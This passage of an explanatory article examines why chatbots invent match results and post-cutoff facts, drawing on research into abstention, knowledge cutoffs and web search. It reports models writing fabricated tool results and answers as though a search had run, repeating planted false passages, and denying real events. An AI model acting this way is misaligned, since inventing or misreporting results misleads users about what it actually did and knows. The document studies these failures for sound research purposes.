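| All | 784 | 235 (30.0%) | 147 (18.8%) | 402 (51.3%) |

The model got 156 older questions wrong, but all 147 of its abstentions were on post-cutoff questions. Nearly all post-cutoff questions name a year, and almost all the abstentions opened with some version of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei concludes that this model abstains because of the date cue, not because it lacks the fact.

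If Qwen3-1.7B abstains only when a question includes a recent year, it probably won't abstain on "Who won tonight's game?", which names no year. Kazei didn't test such questions. A later section covers how abstention changes with the date.

The sports questions came from an earlier trial and covered the World Series, the Super Bowl and major tennis tournaments. Of the model's 26 answers, 23 were wrong and 3 were abstentions. Only 6 of the 26 were about events after the cutoff, so the trial is a limited test of how the model handles unseen games. Ten of the others were about well-known results. The trial mostly shows a very small model failing to recall old results and naming a famous player or team anyway.

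Fluency doesn't reveal the mistakes either. In the five wrong answers with the highest probabilities, the average token probability was about 0.95. One of them named Theodore Roosevelt, rather than William Howard Taft, as the 27th US president. The five most confident abstentions scored about the same. Across the whole set, the averages were 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with so much overlap that Kazei considers average token probability useless for predicting whether an answer is right.

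The 0.95 is an average probability per token, and many tokens are easy to predict once a sentence is under way. A 20-token answer at 0.95 per token has a probability of only about 0.36 as a whole. Also, none of the five wrong answers is an invented account of a recent event. Four were about facts from before the cutoff, and in the fifth the model denied that Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to *Gladiator* existed.

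#### Pushing the model to abstain

Kazei also tried to make the model abstain by changing its internal state. Just before the model writes its first token, that state is a list of 2,048 numbers. Kazei found a direction in it that separates cases where the model is about to abstain from cases where it is about to answer wrongly. Kazei then shifted the state once along that direction on 30 post-cutoff questions the model had got wrong.

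When the push was nearly as large as the model's state, 97 per cent of the answers opened like an abstention, usually with the word "As", but only 30 per cent were actually abstentions. The others began with phrases like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Doubling the push raised the share of abstention-like openings to 100 per cent, but the share of actual abstentions stayed at 30 per cent. Making the model start with "As", without changing its state, worked about equally well.

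The push of 0.9 times the state's size also reduced accuracy on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Of 30 such questions, it still got only 57 per cent right and now got 30 per cent wrong. Pushing the other way turned 77 per cent of abstentions into wrong answers, so the model hadn't been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly.

Gemma 2 2B was easier to push towards abstaining. A very large push converted 87 per cent of its wrong answers into abstentions. More moderate pushes converted 30 to 40 per cent, and pushes in random directions converted 3 to 20 per cent.

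#### What such small models can show

Kazei tested four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Researchers can inspect and change the internal states of models like these, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT. The experiments can therefore show that a model may write fluently about something it doesn't know, and that starting a refusal to answer is separate from completing it.

They also show that models of similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they abstain. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each got 30 to 32 per cent of ConfabQA right. Of the post-cutoff questions each model failed to answer correctly, Llama abstained on 97.5 per cent, Qwen on about a third, and Gemma on a share somewhere in between. Kazei finds that answering is the default in Qwen, the reverse of what other researchers reported for Gemma and Claude. So it can't be true of every model that it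 says "I don't know" by default unless it recognises a name.

Kazei tested only models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and ran Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the rates don't apply to commercial chatbots. The models also come from different developers, so they differ in other ways besides their training methods.

Nobody had checked the reference answers to 400 of the post-cutoff questions before the experiments. An automated audit, which Kazei says is unverified, later flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous. In addition, 107 questions labelled post-cutoff are dated before the stated cutoff. A wrong reference answer can change whether a response is marked "correct" or "wrong", but it can't create an abstention, so the 18.8 per cent figure is more reliable than the other two.

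### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and in post-training, developers adjust it to give better answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that invented answers survive post-training because the tests that matter most to developers reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

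"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance scores 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under this rule, a student who wants the best mark never leaves a blank, and a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

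Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though an honest abstention may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that if post-training rewards long, confident answers over accurate ones, the model learns to produce detailed fabrications. That would help explain why invented results so often include yardage and goalscorers.

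Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, so the 10 per cent guess earns $0.1 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.6$ and the model does better to abstain. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

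The algebra is hard to dispute, but it shows what a model would do if developers trained it perfectly for these tests and for nothing else. Real chatbots often abstain, and nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's failures on post-cutoff questions are abstentions, so developers must be rewarding other things too. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of any chatbot's guessing comes from the grading.

Asking a model to answer only if it knows isn't enough to stop it from guessing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was given that instruction and asked for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai, which is in autumn. In three attempts it gave three different dates, one in January, one in June, and "03-07", which could mean March or July.

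### What carries over to a match that is not in the training data

The incentive argument applies to tonight's match only indirectly. The match hadn't taken place when the developers trained the model, so no test could have rewarded the model for guessing its score. Tests could have rewarded guesses about older results, but the argument works here only if the habit of guessing spreads from questions with an answer in the training data to questions without one. It probably does, since "Who won on Saturday?" is worded the same whichever Saturday the user means, but the paper doesn't test this.

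Adding web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

Their argument about pretraining is more technical. Generating a true statement, they say, is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They imagine using the model as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often that judge is wrong on an equal mix of valid and false statements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}$, satisfies

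$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid answers, $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated.

If Northport's match has 21 plausible final scores, one will turn out right and "I don't know" is also valid, so $|V| = 2$ and $|E| = 20$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 21 scores gives none of them enough to pass, so the judge rejects the true score along with the false ones. It is therefore wrong about half the mix, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$. With $\delta = 0$, the formula gives a minimum of 90 per cent for the share of the model's answers that will be false. The actual figure is 20 out of 21, or about 95 per cent. A real model would do rather better, because favourites win more often and some scores are more common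 than others.

A model that always says "I don't know" is never wrong. The formula allows this because $\delta$ rises to 1 when the model's answers look nothing like the match reports it learned from. Pretraining normally keeps $\delta$ small by making the model imitate its training text. No such text exists for a game played after the cutoff, so the theorem gives no particular reason to expect a small $\delta$ there. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't imply that the model must invent a score.

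Another of the paper's results applies even less well to live scores. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This result uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing altogether. Tonight's score is certainly missing, so no estimate is needed.

### Whether invented answers are inevitable

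Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to make things up, contrary to several sources they cite, including a *Scientific American* article called "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". They write that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, errors are inevitable only for models that have had pretraining and nothing more.

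That system would not be very useful, and the better argument that false statements are inevitable is about usefulness. Kalai and colleagues themselves mention proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A chatbot has to go beyond its training data all the time, for example to write poems or plan holidays.

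But a proof that some errors must remain doesn't show that chatbots must invent live scores, which are an unusually easy case. A chatbot can keep its full range of answers on other subjects and follow one narrow rule for sport, which is to give the result of a recent match only if the score is in the context. That rule would have prevented "Northport won 3–1". To follow it, the model has to recognise which matches are recent, but it doesn't have to judge how well it remembers anything.

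The rule also prevents very few correct answers, because a model without search that abstains on tonight's match loses only the occasional lucky guess.

### What training for abstention achieves and what it costs

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifts the balance between fewer errors and more correct answers. On the mathematics problems in the experiments, a model that abstains may give up an answer it could have worked out. Reasoning can't produce a live score, so abstaining should lose fewer correct answers in sport, although the paper doesn't test that.

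Developers already train some models to refuse questions they can't answer. According to Google's report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, training on examples of refusals improved the model's factual accuracy scores. For Llama 3, Meta found questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, then trained it to refuse them. Kazei thinks this training is the most likely reason Llama 3.2 3B abstains so much more than Qwen, whose developers describe no such step, but hasn't tested the same model with and without this training.

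Llama's results show the benefit of abstaining and a possible drawback. It invented answers to only 12 of the 488 post-cutoff questions in ConfabQA, compared with 246 for Qwen. But its figures imply just one correct answer, compared with Qwen's 95. Some of that gap probably comes from the models' different training data, since a model can't get credit for facts it never saw. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama abstained 62.9 per cent of the time and Qwen 1.7 per cent. A user who asks such a model about a cup final from twenty years ago may well get "I don't know" even when the answer is in its weights.

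Another approach adds a check without changing the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to decide, from the components behind $\Delta$, whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of $\Delta$, and the gains carried over to new sets of questions and to models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. It also cut wrongful abstentions by a factor of 2.5, though these are the opposite mistake from inventing a score. The check needs access to the model's internal state, so only a developer could add it to a chatbot.

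All these methods have to distinguish last season's final, whose score the model may have learned in training, from tonight's match, whose score it can't have learned. To make that distinction, the model needs today's date and roughly when its training data ends.

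## Does the model know today's date and where its knowledge ends?

Suppose Northport play Eastvale on 14 November 2026, and the chatbot's training data ends in January 2026. The chatbot has to compare the date of the match with today's date, to work out whether there can be a result yet, and with its cutoff, to work out whether the result could be in its weights. If $e$ is the date of the match, $t$ is today and $k$ is the cutoff, there are three possibilities:

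- $e > t$: the match is still to come, and the chatbot can only forecast.
- $k < e \le t$: the match may have started or finished, but the model can learn the score only from its context.
- $e \le k$: the score may be in the weights, though the model can still fail to recall it.

On the day of a match, the chatbot can't tell from the date alone whether the match has been played. The event date $e$ equals today's date $t$ all day, so the chatbot also needs the kick-off time and the current time.

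A model can safely abstain from a question about tonight's match without knowing what year it is, because the match always falls after its cutoff. But "tonight" doesn't specify a year, so a model that abstains only when a question names a recent year, as Kazei's small model seemed to, may answer anyway. Dates matter more for questions like "Who won the last final?", where the right answer changes over time.

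| Mistake | What can follow |
|---|---|
| No date for today, so the model answers as if its training data had just ended | It gives last year's result as the latest |
| Today's date is right, but the model places its cutoff too late | It treats an unseen match as one it should remember, and invents a score |
| Today's date is right, but the model places its cutoff too early | It declines to give an old result that it has |
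| The model places today too early | It says that a finished match hasn't happened yet |

The gap between $k$ and $t$ also grows while a model is in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a promise not to retire the model before June 2027. By then, the model's newest training data will be about 17 months old, and "last season" will refer to a later season than it did at the cutoff.

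### A final that the training data describes in advance

Because reporters write about a final long before it takes place, training data that ends in January can include the date and stadium of a July final, along with pages of predictions. A model trained on that data can generate detailed text about the match, even though the data cannot include the result.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses a critic model to check another model's answer against a chosen cutoff date. The critic may accept a statement that an event was scheduled or announced if people could have known that by the cutoff. It must mark the whole answer wrong if any part says that a later event has finished or that somebody has won it. With a cutoff before July, the critic could accept "Northport meet Eastvale in July's final" but would have to reject "Northport won July's final".

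Small models are poor at making this distinction from an event's name alone. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested four versions of the open model OLMo2 by giving them the opening words of sentences about 29 dated events and looking at the tense of the next verb. The models' training data ended in 2023, but they still favoured the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to February 2026. Post-training made this preference stronger.

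That may partly be because sentences that begin "During the Olympics" usually come from accounts written afterwards. But match reports have the same bias. When the researchers gave OLMo2 a year instead of an event, as in "In 2026 there", it did switch to the present or future tense for years after its cutoff.

### 1,713 questions about dated news

Testing how models behave on either side of a cutoff requires many questions with known dates. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from these, then picked 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week of news.

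They wanted answers that nobody could have given before the news broke. For example, they consider a question about the score of Andy Murray's match against Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open suitable, but not one about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral.

DeepSeek-V3 also graded each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. On 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

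The researchers then put each model's scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average changed abruptly. PELT chooses the number $m$ and the positions $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ of the changes to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{scores between } \tau_{j-1} \text{ and } \tau_j) + \beta m$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\tau_{m+1}$ are the two ends of the series. For changes in an average, $C$ typically measures how far the scores in a stretch lie from their own mean. More changes always give a closer fit, so the penalty $\beta$ stops the algorithm from adding one for every wobble.

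Many models' scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It abstained on 28.7, 46.8 and 95.1 per cent of the questions in those periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may train a model on a large body of text and later add a smaller amount of newer material. If so, a single cutoff date doesn't show that the model's knowledge is patchy for nearly two years.

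The table compares five models from 2025. The second column gives the developer's cutoff and the third gives the model's own answer when asked.

| Model | Stated by developer | Stated by model | Last drop found | Abstained after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 95.1% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 | 77.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 46.1% |
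| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 12.6% |

The three models that abstained least were mostly wrong when they answered. Gemma-3-4B's score averaged 0.14 after its last drop, so at most 14 per cent of its answers scored anything. Subtracting abstentions shows that it gave completely wrong answers to at least 73 per cent of the questions. The same calculation gives about half for GPT-OSS-120B.

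Some of the points models scored were luck. One question was who won a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, which a model with no information would guess correctly half the time.

Ordinary users may see fewer abstentions than these. The prompt told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, and few people type that before asking for a score. Many of the questions also gave a full date.

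Further training can also undo a model's habit of declining to answer. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about 2025, attempting only 15 and getting all of them wrong. Pęzik and colleagues also tested a version with more training, which gave wrong and half-right answers to questions from after its cutoff. Out of 252 such questions, it got full marks on 7.9 per cent, partial marks on 10.7 per cent and no marks on the rest.

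### Later models, and knowledge that fades

Pęzik and colleagues have since added newer models to an online leaderboard, which doesn't report abstentions. Gemini 3 Pro shows a drop in December 2024, a month before Google's stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 shows its last drop in January 2025, though the leaderboard lists its stated cutoff as August 2025.

Those two dates can differ so much because scores fall gradually from month to month. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.50 on events from December 2024, 1.09 on those from January 2025, 0.62 on February's, 0.21 on March's, and zero by June. GPT-5's average fell over about six months, from 1.46 on events from June 2024 to 0.03 on December's.

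One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last few months before a cutoff have had the least coverage. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quite possibly doesn't have the result of a cup final from April 2025, even though the match falls before its stated cutoff.

Anthropic's documentation lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data's end date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both. LLMLagBench's questions stop in October 2025, so the benchmark can't yet check that.

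The best recent evidence on whether newer models abstain comes from finance. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated US facts, such as inflation figures and month-end share prices. In one version, each possible value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". On facts dated after the point where its accuracy collapsed, GPT-5 chose "I do not know" every time. GPT-4o did so 97 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 96 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 78 per cent.

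Those figures are encouraging, but they don't show how often a chatbot would decline to give a score. The models had to give a value whichever option they chose, and the prompt explicitly offered the option to disclaim it. A chatbot that behaved the same way about football would say "I don't know, but my guess is 3–1".

Llama-3.3-70B did worse because its claims outlasted its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, yet it went on claiming to know values until early 2023, seven quarters later. The exact length depends on where the researchers draw the line, although the gap for Llama stayed at six or seven quarters when they moved it. (GPT-4o's gap went from one quarter to six.)

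On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues found the same Llama model's drops in February and September 2023, so a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. In October 2025, Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, described a study of how well models predict successive versions of the same document. In many cases, the version that a model predicted best was considerably older than the model's stated cutoff.

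I would therefore be careful about applying a cutoff measured on news or share prices to football. CutoffBench, a public benchmark, looks for cutoffs using both sports results and financial data. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it marks each answer right or wrong and looks for a single point where the scores fall, so it would miss a model with several partial cutoffs. Sports results are otherwise well suited to finding cutoffs, because they have exact dates and are hard to dispute.

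### Asking the model for its own cutoff

A model can't inspect its training data, so its answer to "When does your knowledge end?" is only recalled text. Grok-4's answer was late 2023, about a year too early (Pęzik and colleagues give November in one place and October in another). GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI gives.

GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and people pasted its answers all over the web. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned that date from those answers, though this is a guess. Pęzik and colleagues instead suggest either cautious training or a mismatch between the model's self-assessment and its data.

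A model that states an early cutoff doesn't necessarily answer cautiously, either. GPT-OSS-120B gave the earliest cutoff in the table but still attempted two-thirds of the questions about events after its last drop. Had it consistently applied that cutoff, it would have declined all of those questions, along with any about the two years before them.

### The year a model assumes

When the context contains no date, the model falls back on something from training. van Adrichem and colleagues measured this in two ways. They asked models outright for the current year, and they also inferred it from grammar by giving a model "In 1960 there", "In 1961 there" and so on, and finding the first year for which the past tense was no longer the more likely choice:

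$$\text{implied year} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

In 13 base models, which have had only pretraining, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. Asking for the year directly didn't work well until after post-training. Answers from base versions of OLMo2 were scattered around 2011 to 2016, depending on the wording of the question. After post-training on example conversations, the answers were consistently 2023.

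A chatbot that isn't given the date tends to answer as if its training had just finished. In November 2026, a model like OLMo2 would be about three years behind.

The researchers also asked about 18 things that keep changing, including the hosts of the latest Summer Olympics, Winter Olympics and men's World Cup. They worded each question three ways and counted an answer as current if it was right for 2023, when the training data ended.

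| Answer | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 4% | 25% |
| Real but out of date | 81% | about 16% |
| Invented | 15% | 5% |
| Abstained | 0% | 54% |

The base models mostly gave outdated answers, such as an earlier host city. After post-training, the number of invented answers fell by two-thirds, largely because the models answered less than half of the questions. About 11 per cent of the answers they did give were invented, compared with 15 per cent before.

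All 18 facts had a correct answer from before the cutoff, so the tuned models also abstained on some questions they may well have been able to answer correctly. The models had 1 and 7 billion parameters, and none of the questions was about a match result, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial chatbot would respond when asked for a score.

### What stating the date repairs

Developers can put the date in the hidden instructions, as Anthropic does in its apps. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with the line "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such lines during training gave exactly the stated year 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for a version that had not.

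The year implied by the model's grammar matched the stated year in only 1.7 per cent of cases, even in the version trained with dates. So a chatbot can tell you that it is 2026 and still choose verbs as though it were 2024. Among newer models, Qwen3.5-27B always repeated the stated year and shifted its grammar to match 53 per cent of the time, the best result of any model tested. Gemma-3-27B repeated the stated year only 30 per cent of the time.

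This is a harsher test than a chatbot normally faces, because being told it is 1905 is much stranger than being told two years have passed. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 in every trial with OLMo2-1B, so the error for a realistic date would be a few years at most.

In the finance experiment, Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict a value, either with no date or after telling it that today was the last day of the month before. Giving the date cut how often it claimed to already know the outcome from 39 per cent to 1 per cent. Its accuracy hardly changed (76 per cent without the date, 75 per cent with it), because the values were still in its weights. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found that models told to reason as of an earlier date often still use later knowledge.

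That leak ruins a test of financial forecasting, but it can't happen with tonight's score, which isn't in the model's weights. For sport, the useful finding is that giving a model the date can change its answer from "I know" to "I predict". But DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more often with the date (46 per cent of the time) than without it (37 per cent).

With today's date in the context, a chatbot can work out which day "tonight" or "last Saturday" means. It still lacks the score and may lack the kickoff time. It also can't work out its knowledge cutoff from today's date, so Anthropic's instructions supply both. If the chat software adds the date only when a conversation starts, the model will still have yesterday's date when a user returns to the same chat the next morning.

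### Denying a match that did take place

The same confusion about dates can make a model reject real news. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in November 2025 that a model wouldn't accept that the year was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". They also cite Simon Willison, who asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the main events of December 2024. It replied that December 2024 was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

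In Willison's example, the model had today's date wrong. A simple lack of training data can't explain the error, because the month in question fell before the cutoff. In other cases, the model treats missing information as proof that something didn't happen. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that was asked when the boxer George Foreman died (March 2025) and answered that he "is still alive as of 2025".

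A football fan might write, "What a final last night!" and the chatbot might reply that the final hasn't been played yet. That reply gives no score, but the chatbot has no more evidence for it than it would for an invented score.

For an event after the cutoff, having no memory of it is no evidence either way:

$$\frac{P(\text{no memory} \mid \text{it happened})}{P(\text{no memory} \mid \text{it didn't happen})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

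The model would have no memory of last night's final whether or not anyone played it. It should therefore neither deny the match nor agree that it was a great one, since users can be mistaken or joking. It can say that the match falls after its training data ends and look it up if it has a search tool. (Models can also reject search results that contradict what they learned in training, which the next section covers.)

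For older events, a lack of reports is evidence that the event didn't happen. A European match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2023 would have been widely reported, so a model whose training data ran well past that date should have treated the lack of reports as a strong sign that there was no such match.

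## Why can a chatbot with web search still invent a result?

A search tool helps only if the current score reaches the model's context and the model reports it correctly. For the Northport match, this can fail at any of four steps: the model has to request a search, specify the right match, get back a page that is current and accurate, and report both the score and that the match is still in progress.

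A failed lookup doesn't have to end in an invented result, because the model can still say that it found no score. The chance of a score with no good source is therefore

$$P(\text{bad score}) = P(\text{lookup fails}) \times P(\text{model gives a score anyway} \mid \text{lookup fails})$$

If one lookup in ten fails, and the model gives a score anyway after half of those failures, one answer in 20 is invented. Better search makes failed lookups less common. Most of the experiments in this section make the lookup fail on purpose to measure how often the model then gives a score anyway.

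### The model answers before the search runs

Sometimes the chatbot doesn't run a search. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models tasks that needed simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping, and measured how often each model reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The rate ranged from 0.0 per cent for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

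Most of these cases came from the way the model and the harness worked together. The harness expected a model to write an "Action" line with a tool call, wait for the tool's output, and only then write a "Final Answer" line. But nothing made the model stop after the action. With a question about Northport, it would go like this:

1. The model writes a request to look up the score.
2. It keeps writing, and since a request for a score is usually followed by a score, it adds a final answer of 3–1 to Northport.
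3. The harness checks for a final answer first, finds one and ends the run.
4. The lookup never happens, and the user reads that Northport won 3–1.

Among the commercial models, 469 runs had no completed tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote the action and the final answer in a single response. A developer skimming that text would see a search request and could easily assume the search had run.

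| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% |

The fabrication figures are lower bounds, because Gurram's automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged when grading the same runs. Simulated tools don't seem to cause the fabrication. In a smaller trial with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8 per cent with simulated tools and 11.6 per cent with real ones.

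These models are all old now, and the rates depend heavily on the harness. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs in this experiment, but in 93.5 per cent when it could use its built-in format. Gurram suggests that developers could prevent much of the problem by making the model stop after an action, or by rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't carried out. The experiment shows that an invented tool result can be partly a software bug, though it can't show whether any current chatbot has this flaw.

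### The search is for a different match

A search for "Northport v Eastvale" might bring up the women's teams, the reserves or last season's fixture.

Gurram tested a similar mistake by changing one detail of a model's first tool call after the model had written it. For example, a request for London's weather became a request for Manchester's, or a date moved by 180 days. The altered call was still valid, so the tool usually returned a sensible answer to the wrong question.

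Across seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4 per cent to 74.5 per cent on the same tasks. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. In principle, a model could have detected that a call meant for London had returned Manchester and tried again, but this was rare. Of the 286 answers that went from right to wrong, 157 came from runs in which the model never repeated the call with the correct detail.

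A chatbot that picks the wrong match by itself is probably even less likely to detect the error, because the result will fit its own request.

### A preview, an old page or a half-time score

Even a search for the right match can return text that looks like a result and isn't one. At twenty past nine, with Northport leading 2–1, the search might find any of these:

| Text in the search result | Where it comes from | Wrong answer it could lead to |
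|---|---|---|
| "Northport 3–1 Eastvale" | A columnist's prediction | "Northport won 3–1" |
| "Northport beat Eastvale 2–0" | A report from last season | "Northport won 2–0" |
| "Northport 1–0 Eastvale" | A live page saved at half-time | "Northport won 1–0" |

The full pages would probably show whether a score is partial or final, but a search tool may pass on only an extract, without the headline, date or match clock. The question "Who won?" adds to the problem because it implies that the match is over. A model that reads "1–0" after that question is likely to write it up as a final score, as a match report would. Grok made this mistake when it reported a partial score of 28–28 between the US and Serbia as final.

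Chatbots sometimes read old pages because of their own security measures. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), once the model had used a connector, which links ChatGPT to a service such as the user's email, it browsed stored copies of web pages so that a malicious page couldn't extract private data through live requests. Someone who asked about an email and then about the football could therefore have got the score as it stood when the page was stored.

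A preview covers the right event but doesn't contain the outcome. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models with passages like that, using 1,802 questions about news events from November 2024 to April 2026, all after the cutoffs the paper used for the models. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three short news-style passages: one supported the correct answer, one supported a false answer, and one was on the topic but lacked the answer.

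The models had instructions to use both the passage and their own knowledge, a warning that the passage might be incomplete or incorrect, and a fixed phrase to write if they didn't know the answer. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3 to 10.0 per cent of the questions correctly, so they depended almost entirely on the passage.

| Model | Correct with the true passage | Repeated the false answer | Abstained when the passage lacked the answer |
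|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 92.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.6% | 94.1% | 27.0% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% | 93.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 88.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 71.6% | 80.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini abstained on only about a quarter of the passages that lacked the answer. It got 4.8 per cent of the questions right with no passage, so most of the answers it gave for the remaining passages were probably wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained much more often, but it was the least accurate when the passage contained the right answer.

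### The page is false

Five of the six models repeated more than 80 per cent of the planted false answers. For an event after the cutoff, a model has little to check a page against. If the only information a model has about a match is a passage reporting that Northport won 3–1, accepting the passage is reasonable, and only another source could show that it is wrong.

Telling a model to check the passage didn't reliably help. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that asked the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to base its answer mainly on the passage. With this prompt, o4-mini repeated 94.2 per cent of the false answers, up from 80.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 71.6 to 60.9 per cent, but almost entirely because it abstained more often. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6 to 56.0 per cent.

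To separate the effects of that prompt's two parts, the researchers tested another prompt on the 902 most recent questions. It gave the passage priority but didn't ask for a check. All five models repeated more false answers than with the original instructions. Adding the check lowered the rates again, by 17.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 for o4-mini. The prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of either instruction.

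Models are less likely to repeat a false answer from a passage when they learned the correct one in training. GPT-5.1 repeated 42.7 per cent of the false answers about events before its cutoff and 92.0 per cent of those about later events. The same tendency can cause errors when the facts have changed since training. A model that learned who the champions were in 2025 may reject a correct page naming new ones, just as some models have rejected the current date.

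Lai and Huang also tested a prompt in which they warned the model of deliberately misleading passages and told it to trust its own knowledge first. On the recent questions, the prompt lowered o4-mini's rate of repeating false answers from 82.3 to 75.2 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 percentage points. A developer could use a prompt like this for history questions, but it makes little sense for tonight's score, because the model has no knowledge of the game to trust.

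Real search results should give a chatbot more evidence. Lai and Huang supplied a single passage without a date, a publisher or any competing account, whereas a chatbot with web search can compare a league's website with a fan's post. Language models also wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no human checked the grades. The results are best read as showing what happens when a model has only one bad page.

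### The tool returns nothing usable

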